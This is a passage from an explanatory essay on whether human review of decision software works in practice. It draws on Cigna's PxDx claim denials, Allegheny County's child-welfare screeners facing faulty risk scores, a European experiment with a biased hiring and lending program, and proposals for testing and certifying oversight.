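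### A doctor's signature at Cigna

Human review can be cursory even when the law requires it. Laws and regulations in many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the American insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

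The system, called PxDx, compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two are not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 of them.

An ordinary denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars to process, so paying many small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. The expense of the compulsory review had therefore protected patients. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed most of the cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx in 2014, it expected to reject more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, which is less than a full review of each would have cost.

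One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had used the test to find the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal.

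Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It said that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different code. According to Cigna, the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and most patients who use in-network providers should not receive a bill. Cigna also said that the savings go to its clients and that PxDx uses no algorithms or AI.

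Wrongly denying payment for a completed blood test does less harm than refusing to allow an operation, and the 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx would have checked about five million claims in those two months. But the figure does not show what a doctor did with the claims that failed the check. Cigna says its medical directors review them but has not explained what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds.

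Patients sued Cigna. According to Thomson Reuters, a federal court in 2025 dismissed their claims for wrongly denied benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but it let part of the case continue. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time.

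The dispute over the word "algorithm" may matter less under SB 1120, which also covers "other software". The law requires an individual decision, which seems to rule out signing denials in batches. But to enforce that requirement, a regulator would need evidence beyond a signature, such as a log of which records each doctor opened and for how long.

### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

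The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

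The county later discovered that, because of a fault, some of the program's database searches had returned zeros where there should have been a record, so a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. The analysis covered 11,802 reports and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

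Screeners chose to investigate 66% of the cases that the program flagged for investigation, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. They more clearly resisted errors that made the score too low. When the program showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

The investigations suggest that the screeners were right to be suspicious, and that they were responding to real signs of need rather than ignoring the program at random. Of the cases they investigated in that range, social workers offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, but in only 15% of the others.

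They could do this because they had information the program lacked. They heard what the caller said, and they could look up the family's welfare and criminal records in the county's database, which still held the correct entries even when the program had read them as zeros. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The original records gave them an independent check, which the approvers at Citibank lacked.

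The screeners did take the program into account. They continued to investigate about 45% of all reports, probably because the county had no capacity for more, but they shifted towards higher-risk cases. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined past records of ordinary work, so they could not test which part of the arrangement had helped. They also ask whether screeners hired after the program arrived would do as well without the earlier experience. The 57% figure is hard to interpret, because a case with a true score of 17 might deserve an investigation anyway. Still, these were trained staff making real decisions. Green mentions the study as an exception to the general pattern, but it also suggests that oversight can work when the reviewer can easily consult a separate source of facts.

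### Recruiters and bankers with a biased program

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a different kind of error, discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times.

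The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" one that used neither. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

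| Recommendations | Professionals | Effect of gender on their choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women |
| Fair program | 474 | No clear preference |
| Generic program | 477 | Favoured men |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. The generic program turned their slight preference for women into a preference for men and led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair program did not remove the bias by nationality, because many professionals preferred applicants from their own country.

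This happened even though the professionals often rejected the advice. When the program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the programs partly to suit their own preferences, but the generic program's bias still affected their choices enough to change the overall result.

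The finding undermines a common test of whether oversight is real. According to Green, European and British guidance warns that regulators should treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. These professionals disagreed often enough to pass that test easily, but they did not correct the bias.

The experiment made correction difficult. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned the most by following either program. They were not told to prevent discrimination. But real employers also reward performance, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule AI.

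The professionals also had no facts that the programs lacked, because the researchers had deliberately given both the same information about applicants. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, could consult the caller and the county's records. Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time, because a recruiter may have a reasonable explanation each time for choosing a man over a woman. Only the totals show that the program favours men, so a better check would be for someone to compare them regularly and correct the program.

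### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green proposes making institutions show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it. Until they do, regulators should assume that people cannot oversee it. Green does not want governments simply to remove the human reviewer.

Under Green's proposal, a public agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the software was. For other uses, the software's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much judgement the decision needs. Software could make most of the decisions if it is reliable and the task follows clear rules. People should decide alone if the software is unreliable and the task needs judgement. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves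 their decisions.

The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report before the system came into use. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology and must publish a report on it first. Councillors can rubber-stamp a report too, especially a technical one. But they would make one decision per system instead of thousands, so they could spend weeks on each one and consult outside experts.

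*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. Checklists take few resources but are easy to satisfy. On a checklist, Cigna might have truthfully answered yes to whether a qualified doctor signed each denial and whether that doctor had the power to refuse.

An experiment would have to measure what the reviewer adds. Researchers could give reviewers past cases with known answers, including some the software got wrong, and compare the software alone, the reviewer alone and the two together. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because such studies are quick, and then testing the staff who will do the work. Testing the staff matters more, since an ordinary volunteer could not have read a family's records as Allegheny's screeners did.

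The time needed to test reviewers depends mainly on how rare the errors are. With 100 planted errors, a test that found a catch rate of 60% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. If the planted errors made up one case in 100, as they might in real work, reviewers would have to examine 10,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that is almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Making errors more common would shorten the test, but because of the low-prevalence effect it would also make reviewers look better than they are.

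A government that plans to use a system on millions of people can afford a test that takes one person a year. A small town may not be able to, but several towns could share the results if their staff use the same software with the same records and have similar workloads. They would need to repeat the test if any of these changed.

Tests before launch also cannot show how reviewers will behave after two years of routine work. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff overrule the software more often for one racial group than another. An agency can also recalculate a sample of old scores from corrected records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, and see whether staff resisted the scores that were wrong. It should not test staff by planting false reports of child abuse in live work, because a family might face an investigation.

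To judge whether people get a fair hearing, an agency would need more than accuracy tests. It could record how many people challenge a decision, how long they wait, and how often someone with access to the full file changes the result. Cigna, for example, expected 5% of patients to appeal, and van Terheyden waited seven months.
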